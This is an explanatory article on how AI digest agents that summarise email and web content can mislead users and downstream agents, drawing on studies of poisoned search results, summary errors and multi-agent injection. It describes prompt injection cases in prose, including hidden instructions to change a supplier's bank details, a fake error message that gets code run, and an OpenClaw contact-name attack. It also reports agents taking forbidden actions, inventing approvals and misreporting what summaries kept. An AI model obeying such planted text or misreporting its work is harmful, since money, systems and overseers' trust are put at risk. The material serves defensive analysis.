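Dong and colleagues built an automated test of what happens when search results include a bad page. It has 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks: planted instructions, harmful output, bias, advertising and misinformation. In each case, an ordinary user asks a harmless question. The software fetches five real search results and adds one page of unreliable content written by a language model. The same model then checks the agent's answer for the specific harm the case was meant to cause. Human reviewers agreed with its judgements more than 95% of the time.

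The researchers tested 17 models in three kinds of agent. The simplest runs one search using the user's exact words and gives the model the results. With GPT-4.1-mini, this agent produced the harmful answer 90.5% of the time. When the model could choose to run up to three searches, the rate fell to 77.8%. In a deep research agent, which breaks up the question and reviews what it has found before answering, the rate was 57.4%.

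The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate the researchers highlight, 4.6%, when it could decide on its own searches. GPT-5 in the same kind of agent never followed the planted instructions, but it was still vulnerable to other risks. Across the agents, misinformation was the most severe threat, while planted instructions had a lower average success rate. Developers have trained models to resist commands from third parties, but this training evidently doesn't teach them whose claims to believe.

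The percentages do not estimate how often search agents mislead people in practice. The researchers kept a case only if its bad page had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, which selects for pages that mislead models. Other choices made the test easier for the agents. The researchers used one bad page per case, placed it last, and didn't ask the model writing it to make it persuasive. The models tested date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

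In a separate check on 1,000 health questions, turning on search changed an agent's yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. Users may not notice anything wrong with such answers. When agents chose their own searches, a model rated the apparent helpfulness of their answers at an average of 92.2 out of 100 with the bad page present and 91.4 without it.

Adding a reminder to the prompt that some websites may be unreliable had little effect. Screening the results first with GPT-4.1-mini worked better, catching 44.2% of the bad pages and roughly halving the attack's success rate. The same model often accepted such pages when its task was to answer the question, so a digest agent should probably assess its sources in a separate step before it summarises them. However, little had been done to make most of the caught pages look reliable, and an attacker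 could disguise them better.

### What the clerk no longer sees

Someone who opens a suspicious email can see warning signs beyond its main claim, such as a slightly wrong address, a blurred logo, or a tone that is unusually urgent for that supplier. On a website, the reader may recognise the publisher or notice that advertisements cover half the page. A digest agent leaves out most of these details to keep its summary short, so a clumsy fraud and a genuine notice can produce identical summaries.

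Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the bank-detail notices a company receives are fraudulent, and that a strange sender address appears on 80% of the fraudulent ones and 1% of the genuine ones. Out of 1,000 notices, 40 of the 50 fraudulent ones and about 10 of the 950 genuine ones would have a strange address. A clerk who sees a strange address should therefore put the chance of fraud at about 80%, but a clerk who sees only the summary "Supplier's bank details have changed" has no reason to go above 5%. The summary can leave out this evidence even if the model makes no mistake.

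The digest may also make a suspicious message more credible. Permiso argues that people trust a polished summary panel more than the raw text of an email. This is plausible, but Permiso did not measure it.

### Checking the sender

Mishcon de Reya's *SMTP Smuggling Techniques Bypass Email Defences* (2026) summarises three standards that let a receiving mail system check where an email came from. SPF checks that the domain has authorised the sending server, DKIM uses a cryptographic signature to show that nobody altered the message on the way, and DMARC builds on both to help organisations enforce their policies. A digest agent's software can read the results and omit or label emails that fail.

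Labelling emails that fail authentication would have exposed most of the attacks in one security vendor's sample but far fewer in another's. StrongestLayer (2026) examined 2,042 attacks that had got past Microsoft's filters and other leading products. It found that 77% had failed authentication but still reached the inbox, because many organisations set lenient policies to avoid losing mail from honest senders with badly configured systems. Only 17 attacks passed every check. AegisAI's *AI Email Attacks Grew 5x in 2025* (2026) reports that 72.6% of successful AI-written attacks passed authentication, with attackers using stolen accounts that had a good history. The samples differ and both companies sell email protection, so neither figure gives a general rate.

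Authentication can also fail at the provider. On 1 October 2026, the security firm SEC Consult described a flaw in Apple's iCloud mail that let an attacker send messages that appeared to come from any iCloud address. Apple's systems signed the forged messages, which could therefore pass the recipient's checks. Apple has since fixed the flaw, according to Mishcon de Reya.

Even when authentication works perfectly, it covers only part of what the clerk needs to know. An attacker who registers a lookalike domain can properly authenticate email sent from it. A valid signature also doesn't show that messages quoted in the email's body are real, so Forcepoint's forged message could arrive inside a correctly signed email. Calendar invitations can avoid the email checks because, as StrongestLayer notes, they can arrive through the calendar service. This matters for an agent that summarises both email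 and calendar entries.

### Ranking and confirming sources

A developer can rank sources so that a supplier's known address outranks a new one, or an established publication outranks an unfamiliar site. This helps against lookalike domains and content farms, but it fails when the attacker writes from a trusted account or publishes on a respected site that lets anyone post. Dong and colleagues cite a developer who lost about $2,500 after ChatGPT supplied code from an unreliable page on GitHub, a well-regarded site where anyone can publish software. Ranking also penalises honest newcomers, including small sites that may supply some of the most useful items in a newsletter digest.

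Requiring a second source has better experimental support. Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini with budgets of three, six and nine searches, and found that forcing the agent to use the extra searches helped much more than only allowing them. The table gives the share of cases in which the bad page succeeded.

| Agent | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, model decides when to stop | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
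| Tool calling, must use every search | 49.9% | 43.7% | 36.7% |
| Deep research, model decides when to stop | 63.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Deep research, must use every search | 59.4% | 56.4% | 46.2% |

The software added the bad page only to the first search, so every later search brought in real results. Those results would not outnumber the false ones so easily if an attacker had filled the searches with copies of the bad page. If three sources each have an independent 5% chance of being wrong about a fact, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 8,000, but if two of them copied the first, it is 1 in 20. A rule like Campbell's, which marks stories that several newsletters carry, should therefore count original sources. That is difficult when newsletters don't say where they found a story.

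Web searches are also little use for checking the clerk's item, because a supplier's account number is rarely public, and a page that does publish it may belong to the attacker. The company's own supplier record is a better check, and ordinary code could compare the account number there with the one in the email and report a mismatch. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, since every genuine change also produces one, but it means the clerk needs to phone the supplier on a number already on file.

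### Reporting a claim as a claim

The model can also attribute the statement in the digest, as in "An email says that the supplier's bank details have changed". This wording is accurate whether or not the claim is true, and it adds only a few words. But if all 20 items begin with "An email says", the clerk will probably stop noticing the phrase. Attribution can also help the attacker when the model takes the name from the display field, because "Accounts at Northfield Supplies says" sounds more reliable than no name. The model may also drop the attribution to save space or because it follows a hidden instruction to do so.

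Ordinary code can add the attribution instead, using the full sender address and the history of the mailbox. The clerk's item might then read: "Claims that the supplier's bank details have changed. First email from this address. Account number differs from the one on file." The model writes only the first sentence, so an attacker who manipulates the model can't remove the other two. If the email came from the supplier's own stolen account, the warning about a new address would disappear, but the one about the account number would remain. The developer could keep the digest short by adding these lines only to items about payments, passwords and other matters where a false claim could do serious harm. The code then has to recognise those items reliably, and an attacker will try to word the email to avoid being recognised.

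## Errors with no attacker, and whether users notice them

A digest agent can mislead the user even when all its sources are honest. The model may misread an email, leave out the important part, or combine two unrelated messages. The table gives an invented example of each common error, set in the clerk's inbox.

| Error | What the source says | What the digest says |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "Please return the signed contract." | The client wants the signed contract by Friday. |
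| Omission | A supplier warns that criminals are sending false invoices in its name. | Nothing |
| Lost qualifier | "If the audit overruns, we may pay late." | The customer will pay late. |
| Overgeneralisation | Three of the company's 12 branches overspent on travel in May. | Branches overspend on travel. |
| Wrong attribution | A manager's email quotes the auditor's objection to an expense. | The manager objects to the expense. |
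| Merged sources | Invoice 114, for $900, is overdue. Invoice 141, for $9,000, is paid. | Invoice 114, for $9,000, is overdue. |
| Stale fact | A web page from 2023 gives that year's filing deadline. | The filing deadline is 31 March. |

The stale deadline would pass a test of faithfulness to the source, since the page does give that date. The other errors would fail, except the omission, which the test would miss because the summary contains no statement to check.

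Omission is the hardest of these errors to measure because a digest is supposed to leave most things out. Even on a perfect day, 25 of the clerk's 45 sources get no item, and two careful people could disagree about which 25 those should be. Researchers therefore need two separate measures:

- faithfulness = claims in the digest that the sources support ÷ all claims in the digest
- coverage = important claims that the digest includes ÷ all important claims in the sources

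Suppose the digest makes 20 claims, all of them correct, but includes only nine of the 12 things the clerk needed to know that morning. Its faithfulness is 100% and its coverage is 75%. Someone can measure faithfulness by checking the 20 claims against their sources, but to measure coverage they have to read all 45 sources and decide what was important, which is the work the digest was meant to save. A model can also improve its faithfulness by writing less, since a digest of one correct sentence would score 100%.

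The clerk has the same difficulty. An invented deadline may look odd to someone who knows the client, but nothing in the summary shows that a fraud warning was left out.

### News answers checked by journalists

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters, is one of the largest tests of AI on current affairs. In the study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions from real audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any opinions the assistant had added.

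They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and 81% had a problem of some kind. Sourcing was the most common cause, with significant problems in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other assistants, mainly because of its sourcing. All four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%.

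For a digest agent, the 20% figure is probably a better guide than the 45%. Some of the sourcing problems were missing or irrelevant links, and the software around a digest agent can supply the links itself because it has a record of which emails it fetched.

Most of the errors in the table came from these answers. When the Dutch broadcaster asked who the Pope was, Copilot named Francis and added in the same answer that he had died on 21 April. On bird flu, Copilot reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", although the article it cited attributed the words to one of his ministers. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations.

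The assistants often drew on several articles at once, as a digest agent does when it combines newsletters. Finland's broadcaster, Yle, noticed that they mixed information from articles published at different times, especially on developing stories. Significant problems other than sourcing affected 47% of the answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A death toll can rise for days, so two articles can give different figures that were both correct when published. A morning digest mostly covers things that have just changed, so it is more like the earthquake question.

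These results predate current models. The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025, when free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in this round. The share of Gemini's answers that were inaccurate fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o both times, did not become more accurate. The comparison is rough, because the BBC changed some of its methods and moved from paid to free versions of several assistants. Today's models probably do better, but these figures can't be used to estimate how much better.

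*Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a repeat in Poland gave similar results. The press research organisation Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa presented the repeat in January 2026. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) still cited the 2025 figures.

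### Science summaries that claim too much

Lost qualifiers and overgeneralisation are less obvious than plain factual errors, and they matter to anyone whose agent reads research. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it applied a result to a whole category without a number or other limit, put a past result in the present tense, or gave advice. They classed a summary as overgeneralised if it contained a broad conclusion and the original did not.

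For example, one abstract concluded that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's Llama 3.3 model described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. Its summary omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the placebo, and added a claim about safety that was not in the original conclusion.

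Peters and Chin-Yee also varied the request. The table shows how often four of the newer models overgeneralised when they summarised 100 medical abstracts.

| Model | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |

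Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether this resembles telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. A developer who adds "do not introduce any inaccuracies" to a digest agent's prompt should measure the effect before relying on it.

Human experts had summarised the same 100 articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the originals. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Odds ratios can make a difference sound larger than the underlying shares do, though. The paper gives a ratio of 39 for Llama 3.3 against the original abstracts, based on broad conclusions in 20 of the 100 medical abstracts and 89 of Llama's summaries.

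The definition of overgeneralisation is also strict. One original reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain type of irregular heartbeat, and the summary was counted as an overgeneralisation because it used the present tense. Many readers would accept that change. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether the originals had made the broader claims, not whether those claims were justified. The share of ChatGPT-4o's summaries that would mislead a clerk might therefore be far below 48%.

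Peters and Chin-Yee ran their last tests in March 2025, so these results are also old. Several of the newer models in the study did worse than the older ones, so models released since then may not have solved the problem. None of the three Claude versions tested produced summaries that differed significantly from the originals. The researchers suspect that training rewards confident, widely applicable answers, since the people who rate a model's output may prefer them to hedged ones.

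Two of their remedies are easy to apply in a digest agent. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with a setting of 0.7. They also suggest instructing the model to report results in the past tense. It may also help to follow Campbell's rule that each study in the brief comes with a note of its sample, funder and what the researchers measured. If the model leaves out the sample size, there is an empty space where it should be.

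### How small errors add up

An error rate that sounds low for one item can be high for a whole digest. If each item has a 2% chance of containing an error, and the errors are independent, the chance that a 20-item digest has at least one is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

The clerk would receive a digest with an error about every third day. The chance of at least one error over a working week of 100 items is 87%.

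The 2% is an assumption, but the EBU's results make it plausible. In that test, 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems. If each answer had made ten claims and the errors were independent, that would mean an error rate of about 2.2% per claim.

In practice, one fault often causes several errors. A converter that loses one column of a table can corrupt every item drawn from that table, and a model that mistakes today's date can get several deadlines wrong. The average stays at 0.4 errors per digest, but the errors fall on fewer days.

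| How the errors arise | Days with at least one error | Average number of errors on those days |
|---|---|---|
| Each item independently | 33% | 1.2 |
| In groups of four items | 9.6% | 4.2 |
| All 20 items together | 2% | 20 |

Errors are easier to notice when several occur together. A clerk who opens the sources of two items chosen at random from 20 has a 10% chance of finding an error if one item is wrong, and a 37% chance if four are.

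Errors also build up when one summary feeds another. A newsletter summarises a study, the agent summarises the newsletter, and a final step shortens that summary for the digest. If each step independently has a 95% chance of preserving a given claim, the chance that all three preserve it is 0.95³, or about 86%. Campbell's rule of following links to the original study removes one of these steps, but summarising every email in a separate model call to limit what a hijacked model can leak adds another.

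An average of 95% can also hide a big difference between kinds of claim. Suppose nine in ten claims are main points, which each step preserves 99% of the time, and one in ten is a qualifier, which each step preserves 59% of the time. The average for one step is still 95%. After three steps, 89% of all claims survive, which is better than the 86% above. But 97% of the main points survive and only 21% of the qualifiers, so the user would miss most of the reasons for caution.

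### What automated checks catch

Software can check a digest before the clerk sees it. A common method splits the digest into single claims, finds the passage behind each one, and has a model judge whether the passage supports the claim. This would probably catch the invented Friday deadline, because the client's email doesn't mention Friday. A checker could easily miss a small change of meaning. In the EBU's test, for example, ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", where the source suggested he lacked "preparation".

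The method also can't detect a claim that was wrong or out of date in the source. The claim about the Oxford vaccine trial would probably pass, because the 2006 article supports it. Ordinary code can flag some of these cases by comparing the source's date with today's and printing the year beside any item from an old page.

Quotations are much easier to check, because ordinary code can search the source for the exact words. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity got three quotations wrong. It had apparently made up two, and in the third it changed "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". A search of the cited articles would have rejected all three. The search has to allow for different line breaks and punctuation, and it doesn't work on translated quotations. It also doesn't check who said the words, so "balanced and fair" would pass if attributed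 to Zelensky.

A developer can also have a second model judge each item. In Dong and colleagues' test of search agents, the judge's verdicts nearly always matched those of human reviewers, but it was given the harm to look for in each case. A judge of the clerk's digest has the harder task of looking for any kind of error.

Suppose the judge catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct items. Out of 1,000 items, 20 contain errors. The judge flags 16 of those and 49 of the 980 correct ones. About one flag in four marks a real error, and the clerk sees 1.3 flags a day, which is manageable. If the clerk corrects those 16 errors, four remain, and the chance of an error in a 20-item digest falls from 33% to about 8%.

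That calculation assumes that the judge catches every kind of error equally well. If the judge is the same model that wrote the digest, or a similar one, it may have the same weaknesses. A model that turns "beat a placebo over 26 weeks" into "is effective" may well accept "is effective" when checking a digest. The 80% catch rate might then be close to 100% for wrong dates and close to zero for lost qualifiers. Developers should test a judge separately on each type of error.

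All of these checks start from the sentences in the digest, so none of them can find an omission. A developer could have a model list the main points of every email and look for each one in the digest, but nearly all the alerts would be useless because a good digest leaves out most of those points on purpose. This reverse check makes more sense for a narrow group of emails, such as those that mention a payment or a deadline.

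Showing the user what the agent left out takes less work. Ordinary code can print the senders and subject lines of the unused emails below the digest, and a clerk could look through 25 of them in a minute or so. Several rules in Campbell's instructions require the agent to report gaps. If it reads only some of the newsletters, it has to name the ones it skipped. If it can't open an article behind a paywall, it has to say so on the item instead of relying on the newsletter's description. If a category has no news, it has to keep the category in the brief and note that nothing significant happened. The model writes these notes itself, so a list made by ordinary code is more reliable.

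### How often people open the sources

Links to sources help only if people use them. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports a survey in 27 countries and territories in which 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Among those who used chatbots for news, 42% said they click through that often, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea, according to Press Gazette.

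A summary can easily lose that distinction. One of the key points at the top of The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* says that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news and "only 4 percent" regularly click through. Both numbers are correct, but the 4% is a share of all respondents, as the article explains further down. Someone who read only the key points would probably conclude that one user in 25 checks sources, when the survey found more than ten times that share. Checking each number against the report would not catch this problem.

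The Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember how often they click, or give the answer that sounds better. Reeves (2026) gives a lower figure in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, where one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

Browsing records give a much lower figure, though for a different product. The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used data from 900 American adults who had agreed to share their browsing. They made nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches, compared with 15% when it didn't. They clicked a source inside the summary about 1% of the time.

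The surveys and the browsing data are compatible. Someone who "often" opens a source may still ignore most links, and many Google searches are about things that hardly matter. A clerk who handles other people's money has more reason to check. But the clerk also uses a digest to save time, and 39% of people who use chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute they do so because AI is faster.

How much people say they trust AI depends heavily on what a survey asks. The EBU report cites BBC research in which just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries. In the Reuters Institute's survey, only 6% of people in Britain said they trust AI answers. People may be more willing to trust a model to shorten a text than to tell them the news. If so, they trust digest agents more than the 6% figure implies.

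In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. The people who read AI summaries are therefore less suspicious than the public as a whole. The gap doesn't show that use creates trust, because people who already trust chatbots are more likely to use them.

Citations can increase trust even when nobody opens them. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports survey evidence that people's trust in an AI answer depends on the news brands it cites. That is sensible if the citation is right, but in one of the EBU's examples, Gemini cited Radio France in answer to a question about Elon Musk when the material came from a satirical segment and the link led to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper. A user who saw the broadcaster's name and didn't click would have trusted the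 answer more without good reason.

The tone of an answer gives users little help in spotting errors. Two NASA astronauts spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, but Gemini told two broadcasters that NASA astronauts had not been stuck in space. It suggested that the question came from confusion with a science-fiction film. Across the EBU study, including questions added by individual broadcasters, the assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. A clerk who opens a source only when an item sounds doubtful will therefore miss many errors.

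A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" has a similar weakness. It appears on every digest, so it doesn't help the clerk choose which items to check. A flag on a particular item is much more useful. If 2% of all items are wrong, 25% of those flagged by the judge described above contain an error, compared with 0.4% of the rest.

### Links, quotations and a phone call

Suppose one of the clerk's 20 items is false and the clerk opens two sources at random. The clerk has a 10% chance of opening the source for the false item, and would still have to notice that the digest doesn't match it. Opening ten sources would raise the chance to 50%. Opening all 20 at 90 seconds each would take half an hour, on top of the five minutes for the digest.

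Random checks are much better at finding an agent's habitual errors than its isolated ones. Campbell compares the brief with its sources every few weeks. If the agent overgeneralises in 30% of items, a check of ten items has a 97% chance of including at least one example, and Campbell can then add a rule against it. If the agent makes an isolated error in 2% of items, the same check has only an 18% chance of including one, and by then the user may have acted on many other such errors.

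For single decisions, it makes more sense to choose which sources to open by what is at stake. Campbell reads the original in full before using an item in class or with a client, and doesn't let the agent decide whether a study is believable. For sharp arguments, the agent gives the thesis in one line and a link, because a summary would lose the reasoning. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that many people say they verify AI answers on health or politics, so checking by stakes is not unusual. If two of the clerk's 20 items are about payments, and the clerk always opens those two, the chance of opening the source of a false payment item rises from 10% to 100%. The clerk would miss errors in the other 18 items, but those errors are less likely to do much harm.

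The software can also show the clerk the source. The model marks the sentence that supports each item, and ordinary code copies that sentence from the email and prints it under the summary. At 25 words for each item, this adds 500 words, or about two minutes of reading. The clerk can then see, without clicking, that the client never mentioned Friday. The model still chooses the sentence, so it can pick one that fits its misreading and leave out the next one, which might begin with "unless". For items about money, the code could print the whole paragraph.

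A link or quotation will not reliably expose a false email, because the digest will match the email. The clerk may notice a strange address after opening the email, but only if the attacker has been careless. The clerk can check the claim itself only by confirming it through another channel, such as by calling the supplier's number on file.

| Check | Error made by the digest agent | Email left out of the digest | False statement in the email | Cost to the clerk |
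|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the source | Found if the clerk opens it and compares | Not found | Sometimes found, from the address or tone | A minute or two per source |
| Quoted original | Found if the quotation covers the detail | Not found | Rarely found | A few seconds per item |
| List of unused emails | Not found | Found if the subject line is clear | Not found | About a minute a day |
| Phone call to a known number | Found for the detail discussed | Not found, unless the supplier mentions it | Found in most cases | Several minutes per call |

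Calling about each of 20 items a day would take too long, but changes to bank details are rare. A company could require a phone call for every such change, whether the clerk learned of it from a digest, an email or a letter. The rule shouldn't depend on the digest labelling the item correctly. If the payment software can't save new bank details until a second employee has recorded the call, the clerk can't skip it, and a mistake in the digest is much less likely to send money to the wrong account.

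## How a summary carries instructions to other agents and into memory

If the digest goes to a payments assistant instead of the clerk, the assistant can act without anyone opening a source, noticing a strange address or phoning the supplier. The digest agent is then a reader agent, and the payments assistant is the main agent.

### OpenClaw's advice

Some developers choose this arrangement as a defence. OpenClaw, the assistant for messaging apps, can run commands and change files on its owner's computer. As of May 2026, its security guide recommended having "a read-only or tool-disabled reader agent" summarise untrusted content and then passing the summary to the main agent. The main agent needs this protection because, by default, it can run commands without asking for approval in a setup with one trusted user.

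A reader agent has no tools worth hijacking, and it keeps strangers' text from reaching the main agent, which does have them. Invisible characters and zero-size sentences normally stay in the reader agent's prompt. Summarising also discards most of what strangers write: most of the clerk's sources get no item in the summary, and a long email that does get one is cut to a line or two. An attacker therefore has to write text that gets through the reader agent's summary and still works on the main agent. The attacker can practise on a copy of the reader agent but may know nothing about the main agent's instructions.

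### Obeying and reporting

For the attack to succeed, the instruction has to survive the summary in some form, and the main agent has to act on it:

P(attack succeeds) = P(instruction survives the summary) × P(main agent complies, given that it survived).

An instruction can survive summarisation because the reader agent obeys it. For example, an attacker's email might contain hidden text telling the agent to end its digest with "Action required: replace the supplier's account number". The agent then writes that line as if it were its own conclusion.

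An instruction can also survive because the reader agent summarises the email accurately. If the email openly asks the company to update the supplier's account number, the digest will include that request. The main agent then has a clear request and a tool for carrying it out, even though nobody has hijacked the reader agent.

A more faithful reader agent can therefore let more attacks through. Suppose attackers send 1,000 such emails, and the main agent complies with half of the lines written by a hijacked reader agent and 5% of the requests that a reader agent only reports. A weak reader agent obeys 20 of the emails and reports the request in another 300, which gives 10 + 15 = 25 successful attacks. A better one obeys none but reports the request in 600, which gives 30. These numbers are invented, but any reader agent whose task includes passing on requests has this problem. The developer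 could tell the main agent to ignore all requests in the digest, but then it would ignore the genuine ones too.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows that an attack can work well when an agent only passes on what it has read. In the simplest version, a user asks to see a file. The file contains a false error message saying that it can be read only by running it as a program. The file-reading agent returns this message to the orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, which then has another agent run the file. This gives the attacker control of the computer.

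A version of the attack that started from a web page succeeded between 45% and 64% of the time, averaged across models, in five setups built with three popular frameworks. Ordinary injections succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the setups where Triedman and colleagues tried them. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked for it directly, but the attack succeeded against it in 58% to 90% of runs, depending on the setup. An orchestrator uses error messages to decide what to do next, so it probably treated the false error message as a report from its own system rather than as untrusted text.

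The experiment used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are old models, and its agents could pass on far more text than a digest would contain. But a sentence like "The attachment has to be run before it can be read" is short and practical, so a summary could easily include it.

### How much survives a summary

No published test seems to measure both parts of the formula for a planted command in an ordinary digest. In their web-page test, Khodayari and colleagues did not pass the summary to a second agent. The closest measurement concerns claims instead of commands.

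Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, studied agents that condense past conversations into notes for later tasks. Each of their 350 cases contained a claim from a source that had no authority to trigger a certain action. For example, a third party might report that the user lives in Seattle, which would not entitle the agent to change the user's address. With Gemini 3.1 Pro both writing the notes and acting on them, 139 of the claims survived into the notes, and 59 of those led to the forbidden action. In the terms of the formula,

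139/350 × 59/139 = 39.7% × 42.4% ≈ 16.9%.

Zhan and colleagues also tested the effect of keeping more unauthorised claims in the notes. With a plain prompt, seven models kept 25.3% of these claims on average. In 21.6% of all cases, the note implied more authority than the source had, for instance by recording the third party's report as a fact about the user. When the prompt required the models to keep the claim, they kept 83.5%, and the share of cases in which the note overstated the source's authority rose to 55.8%. The share rose because more claims survived, even though each surviving claim was less likely to gain authority (67% instead of 85%).

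Also telling the models to preserve the speaker and any uncertainty cut that share to 9.9%, while 82.5% of the claims still survived. Anyone prompting a reader agent for completeness should therefore also ask for the source of each claim.

Survival rates can also change during a single run. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent repeatedly summarised its own history to save space, and the software added ten harmless facts to the text before each summary. The first three summaries contained none of the facts, 53 of the next 63 included them, and the last 72 again contained none. The average is 38%, but it describes no part of the run well. In a pilot, the agent wrote in one summary that it had kept all ten facts, but the summary contained none of them. A developer who checks only a few summaries for planted text could easily get a misleading result.

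### How trust labels get lost

OpenClaw puts markers around text from the web to label it as untrusted, and adds a note that the source is external. It also removes certain character sequences that some models treat as the start of a new speaker's turn. An attacker could otherwise use these sequences to fake the end of the marked block.

The markers help the model that reads the block. When a reader agent summarises the marked text, its summary has no markers unless the developer's code adds them again. If the code passes the summary on unmarked as the reader agent's answer, a stranger's request in it enters the main agent's prompt with the same standing as any other output from the user's own software.

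Marking the whole digest as untrusted is accurate but much less useful than labelling each item separately. Zhan and colleagues tried a similar rule, which gave every note the lowest trust level of anything in the conversation behind it. Forbidden actions fell to 5.1%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell. In the clerk's digest, one email from a stranger would lower the manager's instructions to the stranger's trust level.

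Naming the source in the sentence helps less than one might expect. Zhan and colleagues gave seven models notes containing the unauthorised claims and measured how often the models took the forbidden action.

| What the model received | Forbidden actions | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source in the wording | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim alone, with a separate trust label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
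| The claim with its source in the wording and a separate trust label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

A summary worded as "An email says that the supplier's bank details have changed" may make a clerk cautious, but on these figures it would do little to restrain a main agent. The researchers supplied the correct labels in this test. Labels predicted by another model reduced forbidden actions to zero in the run that had produced 16.9%, without lowering the success rate on legitimate tasks. However, the conversations were customer service exchanges with claims added, and no attacker revised the text to get a better label.

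Software can also fail to apply the label. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes an attack through a shared WhatsApp contact. The contact's name included 65 spaces followed by an instruction to download and run a program, but the phone showed only the beginning of the name. When the user passed the contact to OpenClaw, the software put the full name into the prompt without the markers it used for web pages, and the model ran the program. The attack also worked through contact files and the labels of shared locations.

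The same instruction failed when hidden in an image, and Imperva had expected models to have less training against injections in unusual objects. The model tested was a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is not especially weak. OpenClaw fixed the problem in version 2026.4.23 by passing these fields separately as untrusted data. The Hacker News' *New Attacks Trick OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reported the finding in June, and Imperva says it saw similar patterns in other assistants. Users can also switch off the markers for Gmail and scheduled tasks in OpenClaw's settings, which the guide advises against except for brief debugging.

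### Approvals that nobody gave

A summary can give a remark too much authority even when nobody intends harm. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested agents that summarise their work when their context window fills up, then continue from the summary. They rely on this summary much as a main agent relies on a digest. Chu compared the summaries with a record of which actions each agent was allowed to take.

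False approvals appeared in 0.1% of the summaries from one small open model and 1.3% of those from another, counting only cases that two AI readers confirmed. The true rates could be higher, because the AI readers saw only the summaries that a rule-based program had flagged. Of 42 false approvals in three sets of tests, 18 followed an approval that was later withdrawn. Another 21 followed a comment by a person with no power to approve anything, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval" (cron is a program that runs scheduled jobs). An accounts inbox contains many similar comments. If a salesperson writes that finance is happy with an invoice, the agent might write "Invoice approved" in its digest.

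Chu then replaced the false approvals with neutral filler and reran the next stage. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Chu hadn't planned the combined test of 120 runs in advance, and the tasks were artificial, so the evidence is suggestive. Chu also cites reports from OpenAI that some summaries written during training contained instructions for the agent to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI's checks flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and the company says better grading has since lowered the rate.

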